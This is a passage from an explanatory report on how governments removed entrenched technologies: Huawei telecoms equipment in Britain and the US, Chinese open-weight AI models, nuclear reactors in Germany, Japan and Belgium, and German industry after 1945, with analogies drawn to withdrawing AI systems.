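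Stopping new purchases limits how much equipment an operator has to replace later. Suppose an operator has Huawei radios on 1,000 masts and plans to add 500 more masts each year. It will have 1,000 masts to convert if it stops buying now, but 2,500 if it stops after three years. Some of the older radios will also wear out before the final deadline, and the operator would have had to pay to replace those anyway.

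Dowden expected the purchase ban to delay the spread of 5G by a year and add up to £500 million to operators' costs, while removing the old equipment by 2027 would add "further hundreds of millions". He put the total for these measures and the limits from January at up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years. Vodafone's *Huawei decision* assured customers who already had 5G that their service would continue while the company gradually replaced the equipment.

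The original plan also had a loophole that let operators go on installing equipment until 2027 if they had bought it before the end of 2020, and some had stockpiled it, Verdict reported. In November 2020 the UK government announced that installation must stop at the end of September 2021, according to its *Roadmap to remove high risk vendors from telecoms network*. This gave operators with stockpiles a reason to install the equipment quickly, although they would have to remove it within about six years. Announcing the purchase and installation bans together would probably have prevented some of this waste.

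The government set these dates before it had the power to enforce them. It gained that power through a law that came into force in November 2021, and in October 2022 it sent a binding order to 35 operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists the removal deadlines, two of which the government had changed.

| What operators had to do | Original deadline | Legal deadline |
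|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei from sites significant to national security | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from the network core | January 2023 | December 2023 |
| Limit Huawei to 35% of the full-fibre access network | July 2023 | October 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from all 5G networks | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The pandemic and equipment shortages had delayed a few operators. Michelle Donelan, by then digital secretary, told Parliament in her *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* that keeping the two earlier dates could have caused outages for millions of customers. BT's chief executive had given a similar warning in June, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*. BT had an interest in getting more time, but the government's own security experts agreed to the change. Ministers still asked operators to meet the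 original dates if they could.

BT missed even the later deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network. According to Bloomberg's *BT falls short of Huawei rip out deadline*, it had moved 30 million customers and over 99% of its core traffic to other equipment, including all 4G and 5G traffic. The share of traffic that has moved can overstate how complete a removal is, because BT still had to keep Huawei equipment running in the core for the remaining traffic, which was on its old 2G and 3G networks. The company risked a fine, and it had estimated that complying with the restrictions would cost £500 million in total.

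The government capped Huawei's share of full-fibre broadband but did not order complete removal. Dowden had explained that fibre used different technology and that, with only one other large supplier, moving too fast could make the network less reliable. Britain was thus more cautious with fibre than with networks where operators had alternatives, for which it set fixed dates. It also announced a £250 million strategy to attract new suppliers, including trials with the Japanese company NEC.

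By October 2024 only two of the order's deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, according to *Huawei*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Bryant, 2024). The early dates slipped by months, but the government has kept the final one since 2020. Keeping it probably helped, because an operator planning a network several years ahead had no reason to act as if Huawei would return, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude.

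### The United States paid for two-fifths of the job

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, also began by restricting purchases, but less completely. In 2019 it barred carriers from spending federal subsidies from the Universal Service Fund on equipment from companies it judged a threat to national security. An FCC document published by omb.report shows that the rule covered maintenance as well as new purchases. A rural carrier that relied on the subsidies would therefore find it harder to maintain its Huawei equipment, but the rule provided no money to replace it.

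In March 2020 the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act created a programme, which became known as "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in 2020, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, leaving a gap of $3.08 billion.

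When the FCC approved carriers' applications in 2022, it could give them only 39.5% of their approved costs. Carriers were supposed to finish the job within a year of their first payment, so they had to find the rest of the money, ask for more time or leave some of the old equipment running. In January 2023 the FCC told Congress that many carriers had started work but that the lack of money might stop them from finishing.

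Congress closed the funding gap on 23 December 2024, when it allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Anounces Additional Congressional Funding*. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100% of their original estimates. In May it set a new one-year deadline, which expired on 8 May 2026.

Progress then became much faster. *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that carriers had completed 13 of 126 projects by the FCC's December 2025 report and 53 (42%) by its June 2026 report. The approaching deadline must have contributed, as well as the money. But carriers had also faced a one-year limit when they had only part of the money, and few had finished.

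By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had originally provided. Carriers file claims after doing the work, so this figure understates what they had spent, but the fund as a whole had apparently not run out during the years of shortfall. The limit on each carrier's share more likely held them back, because a small company would hesitate to order a whole new network when the government had promised to pay for less than half of it.

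Even with full funding, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment in their latest updates to the FCC, up from 17% six months earlier. They mentioned rising prices and more competition for supplies, as one would expect when dozens of carriers receive money at once and share a deadline. Others lacked workers, had bad weather or were waiting for permits. The FCC gave most of the unfinished carriers more time, though in March it had rejected two extension requests for lack of evidence.

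One company, Level 3 Communications, at first received nothing because the money had run short. The FCC later offered it just under 30% of its approved costs, and it has until May 2027 to finish removing the equipment. The government has since recovered its loan in full through a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. If Congress had approved the same loan arrangement in 2022, carriers could have started the full job almost three years sooner.

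BT could absorb a bill of £500 million, but many rural American carriers could not afford a new network on their own. If the government orders such a carrier to remove equipment without funding the replacement, the carrier must either break the rule or cut off its customers. Regulators will probably keep granting extensions as long as they don't want customers to lose their telephone service.

### The warning about Chinese AI models

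On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report comparing Huawei with Chinese open-weight AI models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. They warn that if the models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

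American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models for much the same reasons that rural carriers bought Huawei equipment. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models, so the figure excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as these models for the same amount of text.

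Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

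Six months is a long time for replacing one model, but it is far less than the years the chairs predict, and about what the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude. Unlike removing Huawei equipment, replacing a model doesn't require tower crews, permits or good weather. The prediction of years is more plausible for the whole country, because somebody would have to find the models first.

Telephone masts stand in known places, and an inspector can see whose radios are on them. Britain could limit Huawei to 35% of a network because operators can count their equipment. *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* required the regulator, Ofcom, to collect information on whether operators were complying. The American programme also requires inspections. The FCC knew which premises to inspect, but Stealth Communications refused to let inspectors into two of them, and in May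 2026 the FCC proposed a penalty of only $14,000.

Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it, train it further, rename it and build it into another product without revealing where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China give this as their main reason for expecting models to be harder to trace than telephone equipment. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. A firm that uses Cursor could therefore rely on a Chinese model without having chosen one. An inspector could check which model a company was running on a given day, but it would be much harder to prove that the company had deleted every copy of an old one.

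Britain's first step, the ban on purchases, would also have less effect on downloaded models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so a government would have no sale to ban or supplier to cut off. A ban on future downloads would leave existing copies working, and those copies do not wear out. To stop use of the models from growing, a government would have to forbid new uses and rely largely on companies to report what they run.

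The committee chairs propose steps that fit this difficulty fairly well. They want companies to keep a list of the AI components in their products, Chinese models to be barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and the United States to develop its own open-weight models. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but not banning that use, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Cursor has told the committees that it may move away from Chinese models.

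Uren finds the case for a specific security danger rather vague, because the chairs' claim that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems could apply to any AI system. He is more worried that American developers will fail to offer a cheap alternative. If he is right, banning Chinese models now would put companies in a position like that of the rural carriers in 2022, who were ordered to replace equipment but had too little money to do it. Companies could still switch to American models, but those that chose Chinese ones to save money would face much higher bills.

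## Closing nuclear power stations in Germany and Japan

Germany closed its last 17 nuclear reactors between 2011 and 2023, about half of them on dates that parliament had set years ahead. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and fourteen months later none was running. Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, so something else must replace a reactor's output the moment it stops. Other power stations did this in both countries, and the electricity supply was mostly uninterrupted. The closures were still expensive and probably led to deaths, and governments that changed their minds have found such closures hard to undo.

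### Germany's changing timetable

In 2001 the German government and the energy companies agreed on how much more electricity each reactor could produce, and the agreement became law in April 2002. The amounts corresponded to about 32 years of operation for each plant, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants* by BASE, the federal office for the safety of nuclear waste. Because the law limited output and set no closing dates, a company could keep a reactor open longer by running it less. That was worth doing if a later government might change the law. In December 2010 one did, giving reactors that had started up by 1980 another eight years and newer ones another fourteen.

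The extension lasted only months. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima. Three days later the German government announced a moratorium, under which eight reactors stood idle, and it asked an ethics commission for advice. According to BASE, the commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power completely within a decade. In August a new law cancelled the extension and gave every plant a closing date as well as a limit on output. The eight idle reactors never restarted, and the other nine had between four and eleven years' notice.

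Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, a deadline set in 2011. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and Germany was short of gas, and the governing parties argued for months about keeping the reactors open, according to OSW's *It is official* (2023). They agreed to postpone the closure by three and a half months, to 15 April 2023, and the reactors closed that day.

### Reserve plants for the first winters

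The eight reactors that stopped in 2011 could together generate 8.4 gigawatts. The danger was a power shortage on a cold, still evening, when demand is high and wind turbines produce almost nothing. The grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, could not rule out a shortfall of about one gigawatt in the south-west if several parts of the network failed at once. The new law therefore allowed it to keep one of the idle reactors on standby for two winters if it gave the order by 1 September 2011.

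The regulator decided against keeping a reactor in reserve one day before the deadline. In *Nuclear plant back-up operation* (2011), the Bundesnetzagentur said it had found enough other plants to hold in reserve, with 1,009 megawatts of capacity in Germany and 1,075 in Austria. Its president, Matthias Kurth, said that having to consider a reserve reactor had sped up the search for alternatives. The regulator also asked the owners of the closed Biblis A reactor to connect its generator to the grid without the reactor running, because a spinning generator helps keep the voltage steady.

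Germany needed the reserves almost immediately. In December 2011 one of the remaining reactors broke down, and grid operators called on the Austrian plants. In February 2012 a cold spell coincided with an interruption in Russian gas deliveries. The operators lined up 1,295 megawatts of reserve capacity, bought emergency power from abroad and twice compelled power stations to generate. They also had to shift far more electricity production between locations, because the lines from north to south could not carry enough power. For the worst-affected line, between Thuringia and Bavaria, these shifts grew from about 100,000 megawatt-hours the previous winter to 2.1 million. For the next winter, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Report on the situation in the electricity grid* (2012) recommended about 2,150 megawatts of reserves, 505 more than before.

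The reserve plants were the same kind of fallback as the insurer's part-time claims handlers would be. They stood idle on most days, and somebody had to pay to keep their crews and fuel ready. The regulator had named the plants and required contracts for them before winter, so the fallback was actually in place. Germany could also draw electricity from its neighbours, which had not closed their own power stations. A company that gives up AI while others keep it has a similar advantage, which it would lose if AI were removed worldwide.

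### What replaced the reactors' output

Germany's electricity imports rose as soon as the eight reactors stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *No nuclear back-up for Germany*. Over the next two years its net exports shrank, and it generated slightly more power from both fossil fuels and renewables. *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, a review of 2011 to 2013, calls the effects modest, including the effect on prices.

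By the time of the last closures, renewable output had grown a great deal, and the three remaining reactors produced only about 30 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The table combines generation figures from Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A Germany's nuclear exit one year after* (2024) with trade figures from Innovation4E's *One year after the nuclear phase out in Germany* (2024).

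| Source of electricity (terawatt-hours) | Year before closure | Year after closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | about 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Fossil fuels | 210 | about 160 | −50 |
| Renewables | 237 | about 270 | +33 |
| Imports minus exports | −21 | 23 | +44 |

Bruno Burger, who runs the electricity database of the research institute Fraunhofer ISE (2024), says renewables replaced nuclear power, since they grew by slightly more than the reactors had produced. His sums are right, but they cannot prove which source replaced which. Germany lost about 80 terawatt-hours of nuclear and fossil generation and gained about 77 from renewables and trade, so one could equally match the new renewables with the lost coal and say that imports replaced the reactors.

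The year before closure was also unusual. Germany had brought extra coal plants into service as a precaution during the energy crisis, and France, with many of its own reactors out of order, was buying German electricity. Some of the fall in coal and some of the swing to imports would have happened anyway. Germany closed its last three reactors without burning more fossil fuel than in the year before, but the figures can't show how much less it would have burned with the reactors open.

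### The cost of closing reactors before coal plants

Measuring the effects of the closures requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without them. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning program on hourly records of German power stations to predict how much each station would generate in a given hour. The program used electricity demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and transmission limits (Deschênes 2022, *Out of phase*). The researchers ran it twice, once with the reactors closed and once with them still open, and attributed the difference to the phase-out.

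Suppose a reactor closes and a city needs another 1,000 megawatts on a January evening. The wind and solar plants are already producing all they can, so the extra power comes from whichever station can supply it most cheaply, often one that burns coal. People downwind breathe more soot and sulphur, and some die earlier. The program repeats this calculation for every hour and every plant.

Jarvis and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2019 and concluded that coal and net imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after allowing for the extra renewables that the phase-out encouraged. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it the value they placed on deaths from air pollution. In their 2019 working paper, they had estimated about $12 billion a year (roughly €11 billion at the time), with some 1,100 additional deaths a year accounting for over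 70% of it. That is above the published range, so people who still quote the working paper overstate the researchers' current estimate.

A phase-out also has benefits, mainly a lower risk of an accident and less radioactive waste. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of an accident significantly to think these benefits justified the phase-out. Yet 81% of Germans surveyed in 2015 supported it. Deschênes suggests that an accident is vivid, while nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

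Supporters of the phase-out dispute the comparison itself. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that emissions from German electricity fell while the reactors were closing, and dismisses as "revisionist history" the claim that Germany should have closed coal plants first. This argument has some merit, because the Green party, which did much to expand wind and solar power in Germany, grew out of the anti-nuclear movement. A Germany that had kept its reactors might have built fewer turbines, and a model of power stations cannot predict what parliament would have done. However, the fall in emissions does not answer the objection that they could have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open.

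Two more studies find that closing the reactors raised emissions, at least for a time. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* compares Germany with a weighted mix of other countries. After the phase-out began, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the comparison group's, mainly because Germany burned more coal. The gap narrowed as renewables grew and had closed by 2023. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* uses hourly data on electricity generation and finds that the shutdowns increased avoidable carbon emissions and harm to health.

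Closing the reactors therefore probably led to more coal smoke for some years, but any figure for the effect is much less certain. Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in how the lost electricity was replaced. A grid operator can see at once whether it has enough electricity, but deaths from the smoke appear only in statistical estimates published years later. Similarly, a hospital that replaced an AI system with something worse might keep every appointment and not notice that its care had suffered.

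### How Japan's reactors stopped

Japan's reactors shut down after Fukushima without a law requiring it. Each reactor has to stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and local governors and mayors would not agree to restarts, so each one stayed off once it reached its next inspection. The sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, ran until March 2012, and the last one in the country stopped that May. Two reactors ran again for about a year to prevent power shortages around Osaka. Output was zero in the financial year 2014, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity* (2026).

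The reactors had supplied about a quarter of Japan's electricity. Power companies replaced them by burning more imported gas, coal and oil, often in old plants they had hardly been using. Japan has no power lines to other countries, so it could not import electricity as Germany did. People also used less electricity. In summer 2011 the government ordered large customers in Tokyo and the north-east to cut their peak consumption by 15%.

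Japan's spare fossil-fuel plants served as an unplanned reserve. They prevented a general collapse, but the fuel was expensive, and by 2014 households were paying about a quarter more for electricity than in 2010. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also contributed to the increase.

Some of the difference persists. *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy Aiming to Harness Nuclear* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) charges at least 10% more than two utilities in western Japan that have restarted more reactors. TEPCO also owned the Fukushima plant and has to pay for the accident, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of restarts. Hokkaido's power company plans to cut household bills by 11% when it restarts one reactor, which may be a better indication of that effect.

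### Higher prices and deaths in cold weather

Regions of Japan had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so their electricity prices rose by different amounts. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and deaths during very cold weather increased, probably because people cut back on heating. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the country's population.

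Neidell and colleagues compared this with the toll of the accident. The evacuation led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to cause about 130 eventually, for a total of 1,362. The claim that higher prices killed more people within four years thus depends on extending the result from the cities to the whole country, as they acknowledge in a research brief. Extending it is a reasonable guess, but people in the countryside live in different houses and may heat them with kerosene.

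The comparison with deaths from the evacuation is also flawed, because those people would have died whether or not Japan closed its other 50 or so reactors. Closing them could only prevent a future accident, so the deaths from higher prices should be set against the chance of another Fukushima and the harm it would do. The study did not do this, so it does not support a headline such as World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. Neidell and colleagues dropped the comparison with evacuation deaths from the abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), but kept the finding about cold weather.

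That finding may overstate the effect of price. Officials were appealing to households to save electricity, most strongly where the loss of reactors had left supplies tightest, and some people may have turned down the heating out of public spirit. The distinction matters to a government planning a removal, because subsidising heating for the old and the poor could have protected them from the price but would not have helped people who kept the heating low out of a sense of duty.

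### Bringing the reactors back

In February 2025 the Japanese government revised its energy plan, dropping a promise to reduce reliance on nuclear power and calling for maximum use of existing plants. It wants nuclear power to supply 20% of electricity by the financial year 2040, up from less than 10%. But by late 2026, more than 15 years after the Fukushima accident, only 15 of the 33 reactors still fit for use had restarted. Two more have approval to restart but are not yet running. One is in Hokkaido, and the other is the seventh reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where renovation work is due to last until August 2029.

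Restarting the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa involved expensive safety work and took longer than planned. TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen (about $7.4 billion) on safety improvements at the plant since 2011, including backup power and a reservoir for emergency cooling. It started the reactor in January 2026 and planned to sell electricity from late February, but an alarm stopped work within days and a damaged electrical circuit set off another in March. Commercial operation began on 16 April.

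Half the people working at the reactor had never worked at a running nuclear plant, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant* (2026). TEPCO sent them to plants that were operating. The superintendent, Takeyuki Inagaki, said staff must learn the normal heat, sound, vibration and smell of the machinery to recognise when something is wrong. They could learn this only because other reactors had already restarted. If a whole industry stays closed until its experienced workers retire, new recruits have nowhere to train. The same problem could arise for people learning to do work that AI has taken over.

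Restoring public trust has been harder than restoring equipment. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Hokkaido's restart, planned for early 2027, will probably slip to the summer or later because a sea wall is not finished.

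Belgium abandoned its phase-out before all its reactors had closed, but still lost most of them. A 2003 law required all seven to close, and the last two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, were due to stop in 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government negotiated ten more years for these two. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law by a large majority, but two other reactors closed later that year (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). Repeal removed the legal obligation to close them, but did not ensure that an owner would pay for new safety work and keep them running.

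The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors from the French company Engie and possibly restart some of the five closed ones. Dismantling stopped when talks began in April 2026. At Tihange 1, seen as one of the best candidates for a restart, workers had been weeks away from removing important control equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors* (2026). Dayanc (2026) reports in *Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* that restarts could cost €3 billion to €4 billion, partly because safety standards have risen since Fukushima.

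The two sides have twice postponed their target for an outline agreement, most recently to 12 December 2026, and still disagree about the price. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover in case the talks fail (*Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

Restarting reactors would be harder in Germany than in Japan. German reactors' licences to generate electricity have expired, and the law does not allow new ones for commercial plants, according to BASE's *Nuclear installations in Germany*. Parliament would have to change the law before an owner could apply for a licence, and the owner would then need equipment, fuel and trained staff. An AI model is much easier to keep in working order, because a company can store its weights for years at almost no cost. Anthropic had Fable 5 running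 again a day after the US government lifted its controls, but it still had the chips and staff, which a long ban could disperse.

Even Belgium's Greens, who helped to bring about the 2003 law, are reconsidering their opposition to nuclear power. In November 2026 the leadership of Groen, the Flemish Green party, asked members to accept that nuclear power could have a role, citing growing demand for electricity, the geopolitical situation and poor preparation for the exit (*Partidos ecologistas belgas se plantean revisar su histórico rechazo a la energía*, ABC Color, 2026). Belgium had had 22 years to prepare, but parliament had already given two reactors an extra decade, so investors in new power stations had reason to doubt that the remaining closure dates would hold.

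## The dismantling of German industry after 1945

After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Germany and set out to remove much of its heavy industry, so that it could not arm for another war. They had complete legal authority and armies in the country, yet in the three western zones they took only a small part of the industry and stopped in the early 1950s. The Allies found that they needed the factories, even though these belonged to a defeated enemy, just as the governments that reversed nuclear closures had needed the electricity at home.

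### Morgenthau's proposal and the policy that followed

Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, made the most severe proposal. His department's memorandum of 1 September 1944, *Suggested Post-Surrender Program for Germany*, called for the total destruction of the armament industry and of any supporting industry that had no other justification. In a paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Morgenthau went further and argued that Germany must lose its chemical, metallurgical and electrical industries. He planned for Germany's neighbours to replace this capacity by building up their own heavy industry, partly with equipment from German factories.

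Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected that month. In a text reproduced by Teaching American History, he suggested putting the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, under international control so that its industry would not need to be destroyed. He also thought that keeping Germans on the edge of poverty would cause dangerous resentment.

President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill briefly endorsed a version of Morgenthau's idea at Quebec in September 1944, but the Allies never adopted it in full. They decided to shrink German heavy industry to a size they considered safe, whereas Morgenthau would have ended it. At Potsdam in August 1945 they agreed to eliminate Germany's capacity to make war, to take factories as reparations for the countries it had attacked, and to leave Germans enough industry to live without outside help.

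### The ceilings of March 1946

In March 1946, the four occupying powers agreed on a plan to reduce German industry as a whole to about 50% or 55% of its 1938 level. The plan, reprinted in the American military government's report *A Year of Potsdam*, limited steel output to 5.8 million tonnes a year unless the four powers approved more. *Time* reported that this limit was a compromise between a Soviet proposal of 3 million tonnes and a British one of 12 million.

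The plan banned some products, including aircraft, ocean-going ships, aluminium, magnesium and radio transmitters. Makers of furniture, glass and bicycles could produce as much as they liked. The Allies wanted Germany to produce less steel but as much coal as possible. Its mines were to dig at least 155 million tonnes a year and export 45 million tonnes of that.

For a few products, the plan required a replacement before production ended. Factories could go on making synthetic petrol, synthetic rubber, ball bearings and ammonia (the raw material for fertiliser) until Germany could import and pay for them. But Germany would have to pay with exports, and the plan cut the industries that had earned most of Germany's export income.

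The occupiers could remove any factory that Germany did not need to reach the ceilings. They listed about 1,800 plants in the western zones for removal, according to Tamás Vonyó's *The Audit of Defeat*, a chapter on the state of the German economy after the war. The list included the Volkswagen works at Wolfsburg, because the plan allowed Germany only 40,000 cars a year and the British intended the Ford factory in Cologne to make their zone's share.

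### Who needed German industry

Former US president Herbert Hoover toured Germany for President Truman in February 1947. His report of 18 March, printed in OMGUS's *Military Government Weekly Information Bulletin* (1947), put the cost of preventing starvation in the American and British zones at nearly $600 million a year, which American and British taxpayers were paying.

Hoover traced this bill to the plan and to Germany's new borders. Before the war, Germany had grown about 85% of its food. It had since lost a quarter of that supply with its eastern farmland, while millions of Germans expelled from eastern Europe were arriving. It would need to import more food and export more goods to pay for it. But the industries that the plan restricted had provided about $1.9 billion of Germany's $2.7 billion in exports in 1936, at 1947 prices. Hoover did not believe that textiles and other light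 goods could make up the difference. Even if they could, they would compete with light industries in the rest of Europe, which needed German machinery much more than clothes.

Germany could still produce about 700,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year for fertiliser, but the plan would eventually cut this to less than 200,000. Farmers would then harvest less, so Germany would have to import more food. It would also have no fertiliser left to sell to its neighbours. The United States and Britain were already spending $70 million a year to supply Germany with oil and nitrogen, which Hoover thought it could have produced itself under a different policy.

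Other countries had lost Germany as a supplier and a customer. Factories across Europe ran on German machines and could not get spare parts for them. Turkey had sold over half its exports to Germany, and Greece more than a third. In January 1947 the Dutch government asked the Allies to revise the plan and advised against maximum quotas for German steel and other industries. Szymczak (1947), who directed the American military government's economics division, called German products indispensable for rebuilding the continent.

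Morgenthau had proposed building up heavy industry in the neighbouring countries. Hoover replied that new steelworks would take years and more capital than anyone had, while large German plants stood idle with little or no damage. He wrote that a "pastoral" Germany was an illusion unless the Allies exterminated or moved 25 million people. He recommended that they stop removing and destroying plants, except those that made arms, and let the rest of German industry work under a control commission.

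Hoover wanted to cut American spending, and according to the bulletin, his views were not necessarily government policy. Others resisted so large a change. Pauley (1947), who had negotiated reparations for the United States, proposed in a June letter to Truman to keep the existing position and make only the most necessary adjustments. But the occupiers' own planners soon largely agreed with Hoover about exports.

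### Higher ceilings and a shorter list

Removals had already slowed. In May 1946, barely a month after the first shipment left for the Soviet Union, the American deputy military governor, Lucius Clay, halted deliveries from his zone to the Soviet and French zones. He was worried about the German economy, and relations between the occupying powers were getting worse. The March 1946 plan had assumed that they would run Germany as a single economy, but the Soviet Union and France did not cooperate.

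On 29 August 1947 Britain and the United States replaced the ceilings in their two zones, which they now administered together. The table compares the two plans.

| Product | Pre-war output, all Germany | 1946 ceiling, all Germany | 1947 ceiling, British and American zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 19.2 million | 5.8 million | 10.7 million |
| Passenger cars | 245,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
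| Commercial vehicles | 59,000 | 40,000 | 61,500 |
| Machine tools (reichsmarks) | 645 million | 74 million | 170 million |

The pre-war figures are for 1936, except the one for machine tools, which is for 1938.

The 1947 *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones*, published by German History in Documents and Images, estimated that the two zones needed imports worth at least $2 billion a year. The same area had exported about $1.75 billion worth of goods in 1936, at 1947 prices, so it would have to export roughly 15% more than before the war to pay for them. If only the unrestricted industries exported more, their exports would have to rise by about 90%, which the planners called "obviously impracticable". The planners also admitted that 5.8 million tonnes of steel would not have been enough even for the small economy that the Allies had planned in 1946.

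The higher production limits left fewer factories to remove. The British and American list fell to 859 plants, and the French list had another 176. Volkswagen was safe from dismantling because the British and American zones were now allowed to make four times as many cars. France feared a German revival, and the Soviet Union accused the United States of restoring Germany's strength. Willard Thorp, an American official, replied that the United States would not promote German recovery at the expense of the rest of Europe, according to Papers Past's *Recovery of Germany*.

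Removals from the shorter list continued. At a Senate hearing on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, one senator summed up the government's reasons for not suspending them. The main reason was that Germany would not need the remaining plants to reach the output planned for the next five years (hearing transcript, Marshall Foundation, 2014). The government was thus still willing to remove factories, provided that the United States would not have to pay to make up for their loss.

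In April 1949 the western powers spared all or part of another 159 plants. That November they reached a wider settlement with Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany, newly formed from the three western zones. *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949) took 18 large works off the dismantling list, including eleven that made synthetic oil or rubber and seven that made steel, and ended dismantling in West Berlin. Economists estimated that this would save about 50,000 jobs, according to a CBS report from the time, *Adenauer Negotiates Greater Sovereignty for West Germany* (2017). By 1950 the occupiers had finished dismantling most of the plants still on the list.

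### How much they removed, and what held production down

West Germany lost about 4% of its industrial capital through reparations and restitution, measured by the original value of buildings and machinery. Bombing and ground fighting had destroyed about 17%. But German firms had invested so heavily before and during the war that West Germany still had considerably more industrial capital in 1948 than before the war.

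Some industries lost much more than the average. According to Fandom's wiki article *Morgenthau Plan*, by 1950 the Allies had removed equipment from 706 plants in western Germany and cut steel capacity by 6.7 million tonnes, about a third of Germany's total steel output in 1936.

The steel ceiling, however, did not limit production before late 1948, because output never came near even the 5.8 million tonnes allowed in 1946. When the British and Americans raised the limit to 10.7 million, experts thought the industry would need until 1951 to reach it, according to Time's *Economics*. Economic historians have therefore looked for other causes of the slump, and they disagree about which mattered most.

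Werner Abelshauser, a German economic historian, blames damaged railways for the sharp fall in industrial output in the British and American zones during the severe winter of 1946–47. Miners in the Ruhr increased production by 24% that winter, but the canals had frozen and there were too few trains to take the coal away. Stocks at the mines rose from 318,000 tonnes to 1.2 million while factories closed for lack of fuel.

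Christoph Buchheim puts more weight on money and controls. The occupiers kept the wartime limits on prices and wages, although Germany had far more money in circulation than goods to buy. Firms that sold at official prices received almost worthless cash, so firms hoarded materials or bartered instead. By the end of 1947 many had enough materials for a year's production. The occupiers also required foreign buyers to pay in dollars or another approved currency, which neighbouring countries did not have. As a result, West German exports in 1947 were about 5% of what all Germany had exported in 1936.

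These explanations fit different periods. By November 1947 the railways had as many working locomotives as before the war, and by February they had cleared most of the coal. Transport therefore explains the first winters better than it explains early 1948, when firms were holding back goods until the new currency arrived in June. Scholars also disagree about how much the new currency helped. Abelshauser thinks recovery was well under way before it, a view that Ritschl (1985) challenges. Both sides rely on production figures for 1948 and 1949, which are hard to interpret because firms had an incentive to hide their output before the currency reform.

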